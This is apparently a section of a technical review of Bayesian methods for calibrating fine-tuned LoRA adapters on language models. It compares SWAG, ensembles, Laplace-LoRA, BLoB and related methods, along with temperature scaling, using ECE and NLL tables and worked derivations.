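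If the majority was right on half of the split questions, all three adapters gave the same wrong answer on about 23% of the test set, and the ensemble assigned nearly all of its probability to those answers. This estimate implies an NLL of about 2.4 for the ensemble, close to the reported 2.46.

Adding more adapters would not have corrected the overconfidence. When three adapters split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two adapters disagreed on about 12% of questions. The average share of adapters that prefer the less popular answer cannot exceed this figure, however many are added. The ensemble's mean confidence could therefore fall by at most 12 points, to about 87%, which would still exceed accuracy by about 19 points unless accuracy also rose.

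The same reasoning suggests that the two Qwen2 adapters disagreed on only about 5% of the ARC-Challenge questions, although each got 13% wrong. Akturk and colleagues reduced a single adapter's ECE to 4.4 points with temperature scaling, while the ensemble's ECE was 10.1. Most of the overconfidence was therefore common to both adapters.

### Adapters can also be too similar

By contrast, the members of the five-adapter Llama 2 ensemble were less overconfident to begin with, but they gave almost the same predictions. The Brier score can be used to measure how much they differed, because averaging predictions lowers it by exactly the average squared distance between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's. On OpenBookQA, the score was 0.33 both before and after averaging, so the average squared distance was at most about 0.01. If the adapters differed mainly on two options, a typical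 adapter's probabilities were within about 7 percentage points of the average.

These adapters had probably trained for less time, or in smaller steps, than those of Yang and colleagues, so they would have had less opportunity to diverge. The gains in the table are generally larger where the individual adapters were more confident. On OpenBookQA, the Qwen2 adapters gave nearly all their wrong answers with close to full confidence, and averaging just two of them cut NLL by a quarter. Averaging five Llama 2 adapters, which were much less confident, did not reduce NLL.

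The number of members therefore does not explain the conflict, although it does matter within a single experiment. Wang and colleagues trained 20 adapters and found that each added member improved accuracy and calibration by less than the one before. On crop images, Farag and colleagues found that calibration kept improving beyond five members even though accuracy had almost stopped rising.

Balabanov and Linander used a learning rate of 0.000005 on CommonsenseQA and a quarter of that on MMLU, compared with 0.00005 in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Balabanov and Linander also used a penalty ten times as strong on MMLU as on CommonsenseQA. A low learning rate and a strong penalty both keep adapters close to their common starting point, so the small training sets may not be the only reason for the lack of benefit on MMLU. Onal and colleagues do not give the learning rate for their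 ensemble, so readers cannot check this explanation against their result.

Wang and colleagues got their lowest NLL by combining averaging with strong weight decay on $B$. This decay limits the size of the logits but may still give the adapters enough training time to diverge from one another.

Averaging can worsen calibration if the members are not overconfident. On an image task with 100 classes, Mühlematter and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.4 points for a single adapter. Averaging sixteen adapters raised accuracy by 3 points, but ECE rose to 3.5 points because accuracy increased more than confidence. On a skin lesion task, where single adapters were overconfident, averaging reduced ECE from 8.5 to 3.7 points.

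### SWAG against an ensemble of five

Onal and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of single-run SWAG with an ordinary ensemble on Llama 2. In each cell, the ensemble of five comes first and SWAG second.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.0%, 81.9% | 9.0, 4.8 | 0.68, 0.60 | 0.33, 0.28 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.8%, 77.0% | 4.5, 11.0 | 0.65, 0.79 | 0.33, 0.36 |
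| ARC-Easy | 77.5%, 80.9% | 6.6, 6.5 | 0.67, 0.62 | 0.33, 0.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.6%, 62.3% | 5.3, 10.9 | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.56, 0.53 |

SWAG is better calibrated than the ensemble on OpenBookQA but worse on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. SWAG's lower Brier scores come at least partly from its higher accuracy, which may be due to its extra training.

Comparing the methods on adapters that start out equally overconfident is fairer, but this requires combining two studies. On OpenBookQA, where the SWA weights were about as overconfident as the adapters of Yang and colleagues, sampling reduced ECE by about 10 points, whereas averaging three separately trained adapters reduced it by about 3. The pattern is the same on both ARC datasets. One possible reason is that random changes to the weights weaken the logits even on questions that every training run gets wrong. If so, SWAG improves calibration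 partly by making each sampled adapter less certain, rather than by finding real disagreement between plausible solutions.

### Why MultiSWAG gains so much from extra runs

In the experiments of Onal and colleagues, averaging five SWA models improved the Brier score much more than averaging five ordinary adapters, which hardly improved it. On OpenBookQA, averaging the SWA models lowered the score from 0.34 to 0.26, which implies that their predictions were at least eight times as far apart, in squared distance, as those of the ordinary adapters. On the other three datasets, averaging SWA models improved the score by between 0.05 and 0.13, compared with at most about 0.02 for ordinary adapters.

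The SWA runs presumably moved further apart because they continued training at a fairly high learning rate. They also became more overconfident, so their predictions differed more where they disagreed, and averaging had more to correct. Sampling within each run lowered the Brier score by at most another 0.03, though it clearly reduced ECE.

MultiSWAG's advantage over an ordinary ensemble therefore may not come from the Gaussian. An ensemble of the final snapshots from the five SWA runs would be a fairer baseline.

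### Checkpoint ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Like SWAG, checkpoint ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout get several predictions from one training run. A checkpoint ensemble averages the predictions of adapters saved at different points in the run. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single adapter with dropout left on at test time, so random parts of the adapter's input are missing each time the model answers. Yang and colleagues tested both on Llama 2 7B. Their checkpoint ensemble used the last three checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, and their Monte Carlo dropout used ten samples. The table gives ECE followed by NLL.

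| Dataset | One adapter | Dropout | Three checkpoints | Three separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande S | 31.2 / 3.15 | 29.4 / 2.81 | 29.7 / 2.58 | 24.7 / 2.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.0 / 3.28 | 29.6 / 2.82 | 27.0 / 2.36 | 21.9 / 2.32 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 / 1.26 | 12.4 / 1.11 | 9.8 / 0.80 | 9.9 / 0.83 |
| Winogrande M | 23.0 / 1.51 | 22.2 / 1.41 | 17.4 / 0.87 | 17.9 / 1.18 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 / 0.99 | 15.0 / 0.95 | 12.4 / 0.76 | 13.3 / 0.87 |
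| BoolQ | 4.0 / 0.35 | 4.1 / 0.35 | 1.2 / 0.33 | 3.5 / 0.34 |

On the four larger datasets, three checkpoints from one run did at least as well as three separate runs. Early stopping probably explains part of this, because the average includes adapters from steps 3,000 and 4,000, whose logits had grown less. On the small Winogrande set, the model had already made about 19 passes through the data by step 3,000, so including checkpoints from that early helped less. The method is also unreliable on other models, and on RoBERTa it often did worse than a single adapter.

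Dropout barely helps on Llama 2. With 15 samples, Onal and colleagues reduced ECE on OpenBookQA only from 9.1 to 8.7 points, and NLL did not change. Dropout affects only the adapter's input, and training with it makes the adapter give much the same answer whichever parts of that input are dropped. On BERT-base, Mühlematter and colleagues found that dropout reduced accuracy to 84.9%, compared with 91.6% for a single adapter.

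### Training, storage and prediction costs

Yang and colleagues' 10,000-step run of Llama 2 7B on the small Winogrande set took 2.3 hours. The table's time estimates for each method are based on this figure. The assumptions for SWAG are five extra epochs per run, as in fortuinlab's example, and ten stored deviations.

| | SWAG, one run | Ensemble of five | MultiSWAG of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 5 | 5 |
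| Training time | 2.5 hours | 11.5 hours | 12.4 hours |
| Storage for the adapters | 290 MB | 120 MB | 1.4 GB |
| Model evaluations per question | 15 | 5 | 15 or 75 |

SWAG's extra epochs take about 11 minutes here because the dataset is small. On OpenBookQA they would take about 1.6 hours, still far less than four more training runs. MultiSWAG lacks this advantage because it needs as many training runs as the ensemble, plus a snapshot phase for each.

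However, SWAG needs more computation at prediction time because it evaluates the model 15 times per question instead of five. If a forward pass takes a third to a half as long as a training step on one example, the ten additional evaluations would cancel the nine hours saved in training after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 questions, and the ensemble would need less computation overall after that.

Running the adapters in parallel can shorten response time. Mühlematter and colleagues evaluated 16 adapters together on one image in 14.8 milliseconds, compared with 83 milliseconds for 16 full models run one after another. This should also work for adapters sampled from SWAG, but each one still needs its own pass through the model.

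## Other Bayesian treatments of adapters

SWAG and ensembles use the weights that training reaches to estimate how much adapters can vary. Other Bayesian methods calculate this variation from the shape of the loss, learn it during fine-tuning, or add random noise to a finished adapter. Each of these other methods reduced overconfidence in the paper that introduced it. But those papers' main comparisons leave out SWAG, and the same method can score very differently in different papers, so the published figures do not show which method is best.

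### Spread from the curvature of the loss

Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced, starts from an ordinary fine-tuned adapter and keeps its weights $\hat\theta$. It places a Gaussian around them that is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$ (one divided by the variance), the covariance is

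$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, which estimates the curvature of the total training loss using only gradients. The exact second derivatives can be negative, which would imply a negative variance, but the Fisher information has no negative eigenvalues.

For six million weights, $F$ is far too large to store. Yang and colleagues therefore treat each $A$ and each $B$ as a separate block and ignore correlations between blocks. They approximate each block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The block for an 8 × 4096 matrix $A$ has about a billion entries, while its two factors are 4096 × 4096 and 8 × 8. The larger factor is still as big as the frozen weight matrix, so they store a low-rank approximation of it.

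SWAG runs the model with each sampled adapter. Laplace-LoRA instead replaces the model with a linear approximation around the trained weights. If $J$ contains the gradients of the answer logits with respect to the adapter weights, the logits for a question $x$ follow a Gaussian:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\; J \Sigma J^\top\bigr)$$

With four options, this covariance is only a 4 × 4 matrix. The method draws logits from the Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities. A very wide Gaussian can therefore lower confidence without the risk of running the network with badly distorted weights.

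The prior precision sets the width wherever the data provide little information. Yang and colleagues choose it by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training answers averaged over all weights that the prior allows. At the maximum,

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\|\hat\theta\|^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{f_i}{f_i + \lambda}$$

where the $f_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$ and $\gamma$ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. This requires no validation set, which is an advantage when there are only 640 examples.

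### Why overfitting widens the Gaussian

In the earlier example of a model whose only weight is the logit gap on 640 training questions, SWAG's variance was zero. The curvature, $640\,p(1-p)$, is 0.087 at the posterior's peak, where the logit gap is 8.9. Adding the prior precision of 0.01 gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with about 5 for the true posterior.

If training instead pushed the gap to 15, the curvature would almost vanish and the standard deviation would rise to 9.9, nearly the prior's 10. Averaging over this Gaussian gives a confidence of about 0.93, down from 0.99 for the Gaussian at 8.9, even though the trained model itself is more confident. Overfitting therefore strengthens Laplace's correction but weakens the gradient noise that SWAG depends on. However, with this much overfitting, the Gaussian's width comes almost entirely from the prior, so the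 result depends heavily on how well $\lambda$ is tuned.

### What Laplace-LoRA achieves

The table gives ECE followed by NLL for Llama 2 7B after 5,000 training steps, with the prior tuned on the training data. The last-layer version applies the Gaussian only to the adapter on the output layer.

| Dataset | Ordinary adapter | Last-layer Laplace | Full Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande S | 31.2 / 3.15 | 22.8 / 0.98 | 2.1 / 0.60 |
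| ARC-Easy | 13.4 / 1.26 | 11.6 / 0.87 | 5.4 / 0.49 |
| Winogrande M | 23.0 / 1.51 | 22.6 / 1.45 | 7.4 / 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 / 0.99 | 15.8 / 0.97 | 6.4 / 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 / 0.35 | 4.0 / 0.35 | 2.1 / 0.34 |

On ARC-Challenge, full Laplace lowered negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 3.28 to 0.88. Accuracy hardly changed on any dataset, because the Gaussian over the logits is centred on the trained model's logits.

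On Winogrande S, assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would give an NLL of 0.63, so full Laplace's 0.60 mainly reflects lower confidence overall. On OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, full Laplace's NLL is 0.10 to 0.15 lower than with constant confidence, so its confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

The last-layer version improves calibration much less here, but this seems largely due to how its prior was tuned. Yang and colleagues also trained on 80% of the data, chose checkpoints by validation accuracy and tuned the prior on the remaining 20%. On Winogrande M, the last-layer version then had an ECE of 3.8 points and the full version 4.8, compared with 24.9 for the ordinary adapter. On OpenBookQA, the last-layer version had 5.4, the full version 3.5 and the ordinary adapter 9.8. On the small Winogrande set, full Laplace had a higher ECE with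 the validation set (7.8 points) than without it (2.1).

A diagonal version, which ignores all correlations between weights, gave no consistent improvement in either ECE or NLL.

Fitting the Gaussian is quick. When Yang and colleagues recomputed the curvature ten times during a 10,000-step run, training time rose by 2 to 14% and memory use by about 1 to 5%. Prediction is slower because each test question needs gradients for its answer logits. On Winogrande M, Lin and colleagues found that prediction took 4.4 times as long as with an ordinary adapter, or 1.9 times as long with the last-layer version. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 gigabytes of GPU memory was not enough to run Laplace-LoRA on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, even at 8-bit precision and one question at a time.

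### Learning the spread during training

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that estimating the spread only after training is too late, because the noise should also influence where the mean ends up. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) gives every entry of $A$ its own Gaussian, with mean $M_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$, and trains both. $B$ remains an ordinary matrix. The objective to minimise is

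$$\mathcal{F} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(A)}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid A, B)\bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl[q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\bigr]$$

where $q(A)$ is the learned distribution and $p(A)$ a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. The first term is the expected loss on the training answers when $A$ is random. The second measures how far the learned distribution has moved from the prior, and for one weight it equals, up to a constant,

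$$\frac{M^2 + \Omega^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \log \Omega$$

The logarithm penalises a very small spread. Where noise doesn't worsen the training answers, the spread grows back to $\sigma_p$. Where the loss is quadratic with average curvature $h$ over $N$ examples, the best value is $\Omega^2 = 1/(Nh + 1/\sigma_p^2)$, the same as in a diagonal Laplace approximation. On a real loss the two methods give different values, because BLoB averages the loss over the whole Gaussian, while Laplace uses the curvature at one point.

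At each training step, BLoB draws one noise sample and varies its signs across the examples in the batch, so that they do not all get the same noise. Adding no noise to $B$ avoids large random changes early in training, when $B$ is still close to zero, and also avoids the errors that SWAG can make by averaging both factors.

BLoB can also predict with the mean of $A$ alone, which separates the benefit of its altered training from that of sampling. The figures are ECE and NLL for Llama 2 7B after 5,000 steps.

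| Dataset | Ordinary adapter | BLoB, mean only | BLoB, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande S | 29.8 / 3.17 | 20.6 / 0.91 | 9.4 / 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.0 / 2.85 | 20.6 / 1.19 | 9.6 / 0.78 |
| Winogrande M | 20.6 / 0.95 | 11.2 / 0.60 | 3.0 / 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 12.6 / 0.73 | 8.4 / 0.56 | 3.8 / 0.50 |

Training with noise accounts for about half of the fall in ECE and most of the fall in NLL. Random weights make it harder for the model to reach near-certainty on every training example, and the KL term penalises large means. SWA has the opposite effect, so SWAG's samples must offset it before they can improve calibration.

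Bayes by Backprop, an earlier method, uses the same kind of objective as BLoB but was unreliable when applied directly to $A$. Its accuracy on Winogrande S averaged 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points between runs. Wang and colleagues attribute BLoB's better results partly to setting $\Omega$ equal to the square of a trained parameter, which makes the spread converge faster.

BLoB trains about 40% more parameters than an ordinary adapter. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it took 8 to 21% longer to train across six datasets. The increase in computation is larger at prediction time, when each question needs about ten passes through the model.

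### How few random numbers are enough

Samplawski and colleagues reduced the random part to a vector $s$ of $r$ numbers for each adapted matrix, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. Their method, ScalaBL, places these numbers between the two factors:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$$

Each number scales one of the $r$ components of the adapter's correction. Training fits a mean and a variance for each number, together with $A$ and $B$, using the same kind of objective as BLoB. For Qwen2.5 7B at rank 8, this adds 912 parameters, compared with 1.6 million for BLoB.

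With its smaller distribution, ScalaBL was almost as well calibrated as BLoB. Averaged over six question sets, ECE was 10.1 points for ordinary adapters, 3.7 for BLoB and 4.0 for ScalaBL. On Winogrande S, ScalaBL lowered ECE from 20.1 to 8.9 points and NLL from 1.94 to 0.51, the same NLL as BLoB. A few hundred random numbers evidently vary the logits enough to correct confidence on familiar questions, even though they cannot represent most of the uncertainty about the weights.

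The benefits were smaller for Qwen2.5 32B. Ordinary adapters had an average ECE of 5.1 points, compared with 4.4 for ScalaBL, 4.1 for an ensemble of three and 4.0 for BLoB. The ensemble had the lowest ECE on four of the six datasets, while BLoB was clearly better on Winogrande S, at 7.5 points against 11.2. The ordinary adapters were already 97 to 99% accurate on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, which left little overconfidence to correct.

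Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, switch the components on and off instead of scaling them continuously. In their method, DALorRA, each component has a switch $z_j$ that is 1 with a learned probability $q_j$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j$$

Here $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j$ is a row of $A$. The objective combines the expected loss with a KL term that pulls each $q_j$ towards a fixed prior probability. Ordinary gradients cannot train a switch, so training uses a smooth approximation. At test time, DALorRA averages predictions over ten random sets of switches.

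The motivation is that a small dataset may need fewer components than the chosen rank provides, and unneeded components encourage overfitting. Unlike a Gaussian, a switch has a variance determined by its mean. A component with average strength $q_j$ has variance $q_j(1-q_j)$, so a component that is almost always on adds almost no disagreement between samples. Zhang and colleagues report good calibration without a loss of accuracy, and better results than ordinary dropout on the components.

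### A different spread for each question

BLoB and ScalaBL use the same distribution over weights for every question. *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) makes the distribution depend on the input. It inserts a small random matrix $E_x$ between the factors $B$ and $A$, so the change to the weights is $BE_xA$. In each layer, a neural network with 64 hidden units takes the $r$ numbers $Ax$ and outputs the mean and standard deviation of every entry of $E_x$. The weights can therefore have more noise for an unusual question than for a familiar one.

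The spread of the distribution represents something different in C-LoRA than in BLoB. BLoB's basic objective has one KL term for the whole dataset, so more examples should narrow the distribution. C-LoRA has a KL term for each example, and the combined weight of these terms grows as fast as the likelihood, so more data need not reduce the spread. Rahmati and colleagues describe the spread as aleatoric uncertainty, and it should not be read as a measure of how much the model would gain from more training examples.

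With ten samples on Llama 2 7B, C-LoRA lowered ECE on Winogrande S from 29.8 to 6.9 points and NLL from 2.86 to 0.63. Using only the mean of $E_x$, without sampling, achieved most of this improvement, with an ECE of 7.2 points and an NLL of 0.64. With sampling, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 66.2% on Winogrande S and from 81.6% to 78.3% on OpenBookQA.

Shorter training may explain part of C-LoRA's improvement, since it trained for 1,500 steps on most datasets and 2,000 on Winogrande M, while the baselines trained for 5,000. Its checkpoints were also chosen partly for calibration. A version of C-LoRA that learns one distribution for all questions is a closer comparison. Its ECE on Winogrande S was 18.1 points with ten samples, which suggests that the contextual network helps, provided that this version trained for the same number of steps as C-LoRA.

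### A sparse Gaussian process

The 2026 method Bayesian-LoRA, by Lin and colleagues, makes both $A$ and $B$ random. It borrows from sparse Gaussian processes, which describe a large random object through a small set of "inducing" variables. For each factor, training learns a distribution over a small matrix $U$, here 9 × 9. Two learned projections expand a sample of $U$ into the full factor:

$$A \mid U \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(T_r U T_c,\; \lambda^2 \Sigma_A\bigr)$$

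In this formula, $\lambda$ is a learned noise scale, not the prior precision used in Laplace-LoRA. A normalising flow, an invertible transformation with trained parameters, allows the distribution of $U$ to be non-Gaussian. The training objective combines the expected loss, a KL term for $U$, and a second KL term for the extra noise around the projected matrix.

On Llama 2 7B, ECE on Winogrande S fell from 30.8 points with the ordinary adapter to 4.9. But the NLL of 0.79 was still worse than the 0.69 from giving both options a probability of 0.5, which suggests that some wrong answers kept extremely high confidence. On ARC-Challenge, ECE fell from 26.1 to 9.2 points and NLL from 1.64 to 0.77.

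On OpenBookQA, the full method had an ECE of 5.7 points. Removing nearly all the randomness raised it to 9.8, the same as an ordinary adapter. Removing only the flow left ECE almost unchanged at 5.8 points but lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 79.0%.

Lin and colleagues also tested models that write out solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. For Qwen2.5 14B, ECE on the reasoning text fell from 12.2 to 5.8 points and NLL from 2.17 to 0.51, while accuracy rose from 49.8% to 51.1%. ECE was 7.1 points with Laplace-LoRA and 8.4 with BLoB. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, ECE fell from 9.0 to 6.3 points. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, where the Llama model was already well calibrated, ECE fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

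The method took 23% longer to train than an ordinary adapter on Winogrande M. Prediction took 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Training-Free Bayesianization does not estimate how uncertain each weight is. Shi and colleagues take an adapter that someone has already trained and add as much random noise as it can tolerate. If $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\ell$ the loss on a set of examples, the method solves

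$$\max \sigma \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\ell(\sigma) - \ell(0)| \le \epsilon$$

The method first uses a singular value decomposition of $B$ to separate the directions in which $B$ acts. It then adds less noise to $A$ in directions that $B$ amplifies more, so that the noise in the product $BA$ has the same size in every direction. All layers share one value of $\sigma$, which the method finds with a binary search that runs the model repeatedly on 500 training examples, without computing gradients.

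Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search has the same solution as a variational objective with some weight on the KL term. This is a weaker result than showing that the search approximates the ordinary posterior. The theorem guarantees that each KL weight has a matching tolerance, but not that the tolerance used in practice matches the weight Bayes' theorem requires. It also uses a prior centred on the trained weights, which already depend on the data.

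On Llama 3.1 8B, adding noise to ordinary adapters reduced ECE by about a quarter on four of the five datasets reported (ARC, Winogrande M, OpenBookQA and BoolQ). On ARC-Challenge, ECE fell from 16.4 to 11.6 points. Adding noise to the mean weights from BLoB cut ECE by about half, from 15.4 to 8.2 points on Winogrande S and from 6.4 to 2.7 on OpenBookQA. The difference suggests noise alone helps less when the logits are already very large.

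The tolerance is probably part of the reason. Shi and colleagues allow the training NLL to change by 0.3% of its value, which is tiny when the adapter has almost memorised the training examples. They note that an overfitted adapter can usually take a larger tolerance, but choosing it still requires judgement, much like choosing SWAG's scale.

The form of the noise made little difference. With BLoB's mean weights on OpenBookQA, three forms gave ECEs of 3.7, 3.2 and 2.7 points and the same NLL of 0.33. Independent noise can therefore improve calibration when its size is well chosen, even though diagonal Laplace and SWAG without stored deviations performed poorly.

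The search took about 20 minutes at a batch size of four, whatever the size of the original training set. That was 3.6 times as long as fine-tuning on Winogrande S but less than a quarter as long as fine-tuning on BoolQ. Larger batches reduced the search on Winogrande S to about seven minutes. Prediction again uses ten passes through the model.

### How SWAG differs in principle

| Method | What is random | Source of the spread | Main extra work |
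|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | $A$ and $B$ | weights visited late in training | extra epochs; 15 passes per question |
| Laplace-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | curvature at the trained weights | gradients for each test question |
| BLoB | $A$ | learned during training | 40% more parameters; ten passes |
| ScalaBL | $r$ numbers per matrix | learned during training | about 1,000 parameters; ten passes |
| DALorRA | $r$ switches per matrix | learned during training | ten passes |
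| C-LoRA | an $r \times r$ matrix | predicted from the input | small networks; ten passes |
| Bayesian-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | learned through small matrices | 23% more training time; four passes |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | $A$ | largest noise within a tolerance | search on 500 examples; ten passes |

SWAG needs no change to the loss and no gradients at prediction time, so it fits easily into existing fine-tuning code. Its stored deviations also capture how weights in different layers move together. Laplace-LoRA leaves out these correlations, and BLoB treats every entry of $A$ as independent.

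SWAG's main weakness is that the width of its Gaussian depends on settings the user chooses, not on the amount of training data. In Laplace-LoRA, more examples increase the curvature and narrow the Gaussian, and the prior is also set from the training data. The learned methods, BLoB and ScalaBL, fall between the two. BLoB's spread responds to the data, but the user still chooses the prior's standard deviation, and Wang and colleagues found that changing it improves either accuracy or calibration while worsening the other. ScalaBL adds another manual setting, a limit of 0.1 on the weight of the KL term.

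The methods also differ in what they require. Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA can both be applied to a finished adapter. Laplace-LoRA needs training examples to measure the curvature, but Training-Free Bayesianization can run its search on unlabelled questions, so it can be used even if the original training data are unavailable. SWAG needs further training, and BLoB and related methods must be chosen before fine-tuning begins.

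### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

The main comparisons for Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, Training-Free Bayesianization, ScalaBL, C-LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA do not include SWAG. Onal and colleagues and Dubovik and colleagues did compare SWAG with a Laplace approximation, but from different starting adapters, so it is still unknown how SWAG would compare with any of the six methods on the same full adapters.

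The next table shows the change from each paper's own ordinary adapters.

| Method | Model | Winogrande M, ECE | Winogrande M, NLL | OpenBookQA, ECE | OpenBookQA, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 23.0 → 7.4 | 1.51 → 0.63 | 16.1 → 6.4 | 0.99 → 0.65 |
| BLoB | Llama 2 7B | 20.6 → 3.0 | 0.95 → 0.54 | 12.6 → 3.8 | 0.73 → 0.50 |
| C-LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 23.0 → 3.7 | 1.26 → 0.57 | 15.3 → 4.0 | 1.04 → 0.59 |
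| Bayesian-LoRA | Llama 2 7B | 24.9 → 3.0 | 2.43 → 0.62 | 9.8 → 5.7 | 0.71 → 0.49 |
| ScalaBL | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1 → 3.6 | 1.20 → 0.40 | 6.4 → 2.4 | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 → 10.0 | 0.68 → 0.53 | 9.8 → 7.2 | 0.61 → 0.46 |

The rows differ in training setup and base model as well as method. C-LoRA trained on 80% of the data and used the rest to choose a checkpoint, while BLoB used all the data and a fixed number of steps. The Qwen and Llama 3.1 models were more accurate to begin with, which limits how overconfident they could be.

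Bayesian-LoRA has another problem with its baselines. Almost all the baseline ECE and NLL figures for Llama 2 7B match those published by Yang and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy, and Wang and colleagues stopped training after 5,000 steps. For Bayesian-LoRA, Lin and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation NLL and trained with label smoothing, and both choices can reduce overconfidence without any Bayesian method.

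Ensemble baselines also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues averaged the logits of three adapters instead of their probabilities. Averaging logits lowers confidence less when the adapters disagree. On Winogrande S, their ensemble lowered ECE by 1.3 points, compared with 6.5 points for Yang and colleagues' ensemble.

Reruns of Laplace-LoRA give the clearest warning. All three rows below are ECEs for Llama 2 7B.

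| Experiment by | Winogrande S | ARC-Easy | Winogrande M | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.2 | 33.3 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Rahmati and colleagues | 11.4 | 45.9 | 10.8 | 35.7 | 18.2 |

Overconfidence alone cannot explain the very high ECE values. In Rahmati and colleagues' experiment, the model was 85.3% accurate on ARC-Easy, so overconfidence could account for at most 14.7 points. If the model was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was only about 39%. The Gaussian was probably far too wide, which can happen when the loss is nearly flat and the prior sets most of the width. Samplawski and colleagues saw the same pattern on Qwen2.5 7B, where Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 33.8 points on ARC-Easy despite 95.3% accuracy, but only 1.9 on OpenBookQA.

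BLoB's results changed less when Rahmati and colleagues reran it. They measured 11.2 points on Winogrande S and 3.8 on OpenBookQA, close to the original 9.4 and 3.8.

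## Temperature scaling, dataset size and cost

Temperature scaling divides a trained model's logits by one fitted number. On questions like those in the training set, it removes most of the overconfidence that the best Bayesian adapters remove, and it needs only one pass through the model per question. However, it requires labelled questions held out from training, and it can't detect when a question is unfamiliar.

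### How one number corrects confidence

With logits $z_k$ and temperature $T$, the probabilities become

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. For logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers confidence in option A from 0.81 to 0.55. A still has the largest logit, so the answer and the model's accuracy don't change.

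The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the NLL on held-out questions. Training questions don't work for this, because if the model gets them all right, making it more confident always lowers their NLL.

Suppose a model answers 100 held-out questions with two options each. It gets 40 right of the 50 where the logit gap is 12, and 30 right of the 50 where the gap is 4. The best temperature is 8.8.

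| Logit gap | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 0.99999 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The NLL falls from 2.01 to 0.59 and ECE from 29 points to about 1.

This example works out well because accuracy happens to rise with the gap at about the right rate. In general, for two-option questions, the best temperature satisfies

$$\sum_i m_i\, p_i = \sum_i m_i\, c_i$$

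where $m_i$ is the original gap on question $i$, $p_i$ is the confidence after scaling, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence therefore matches accuracy on average, with more weight on questions with large gaps, but it need not match within each group. If the model had been right on 70% of both groups, the best temperature would have been 11.6. The model would then have been overconfident by 4 points on the first group and underconfident by 11 on the second, for an ECE of about 8 points.

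Suppose the model is given an unfamiliar kind of question, which it answers correctly only half the time, and the gap is again 12. Its confidence after scaling is 0.80, the same as on a familiar question with that gap. When questions have two answer options, temperature scaling keeps them in the same order of confidence, so it can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

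A Bayesian average can do this in principle. If a question's logit gap varies between sampled adapters with mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T_x}}, \qquad T_x = \sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$$

Averaging thus acts like a temperature that varies by question and is higher where the adapters disagree more. To match a temperature of 8.8, the gap would need a standard deviation of about 14. Yang and colleagues sample the logits in Laplace-LoRA because approximations of this kind gave considerably worse results.

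A single temperature also works poorly if the data used to fit it differ from the questions the model will answer. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one temperature to a chat version of Llama 2 7B on general instructions and responses, then tested the model on MMLU exam questions. This lowered ECE only from 29.8 to 27.0 points. Training an extra layer to predict a separate temperature for each token lowered it to 12.5.

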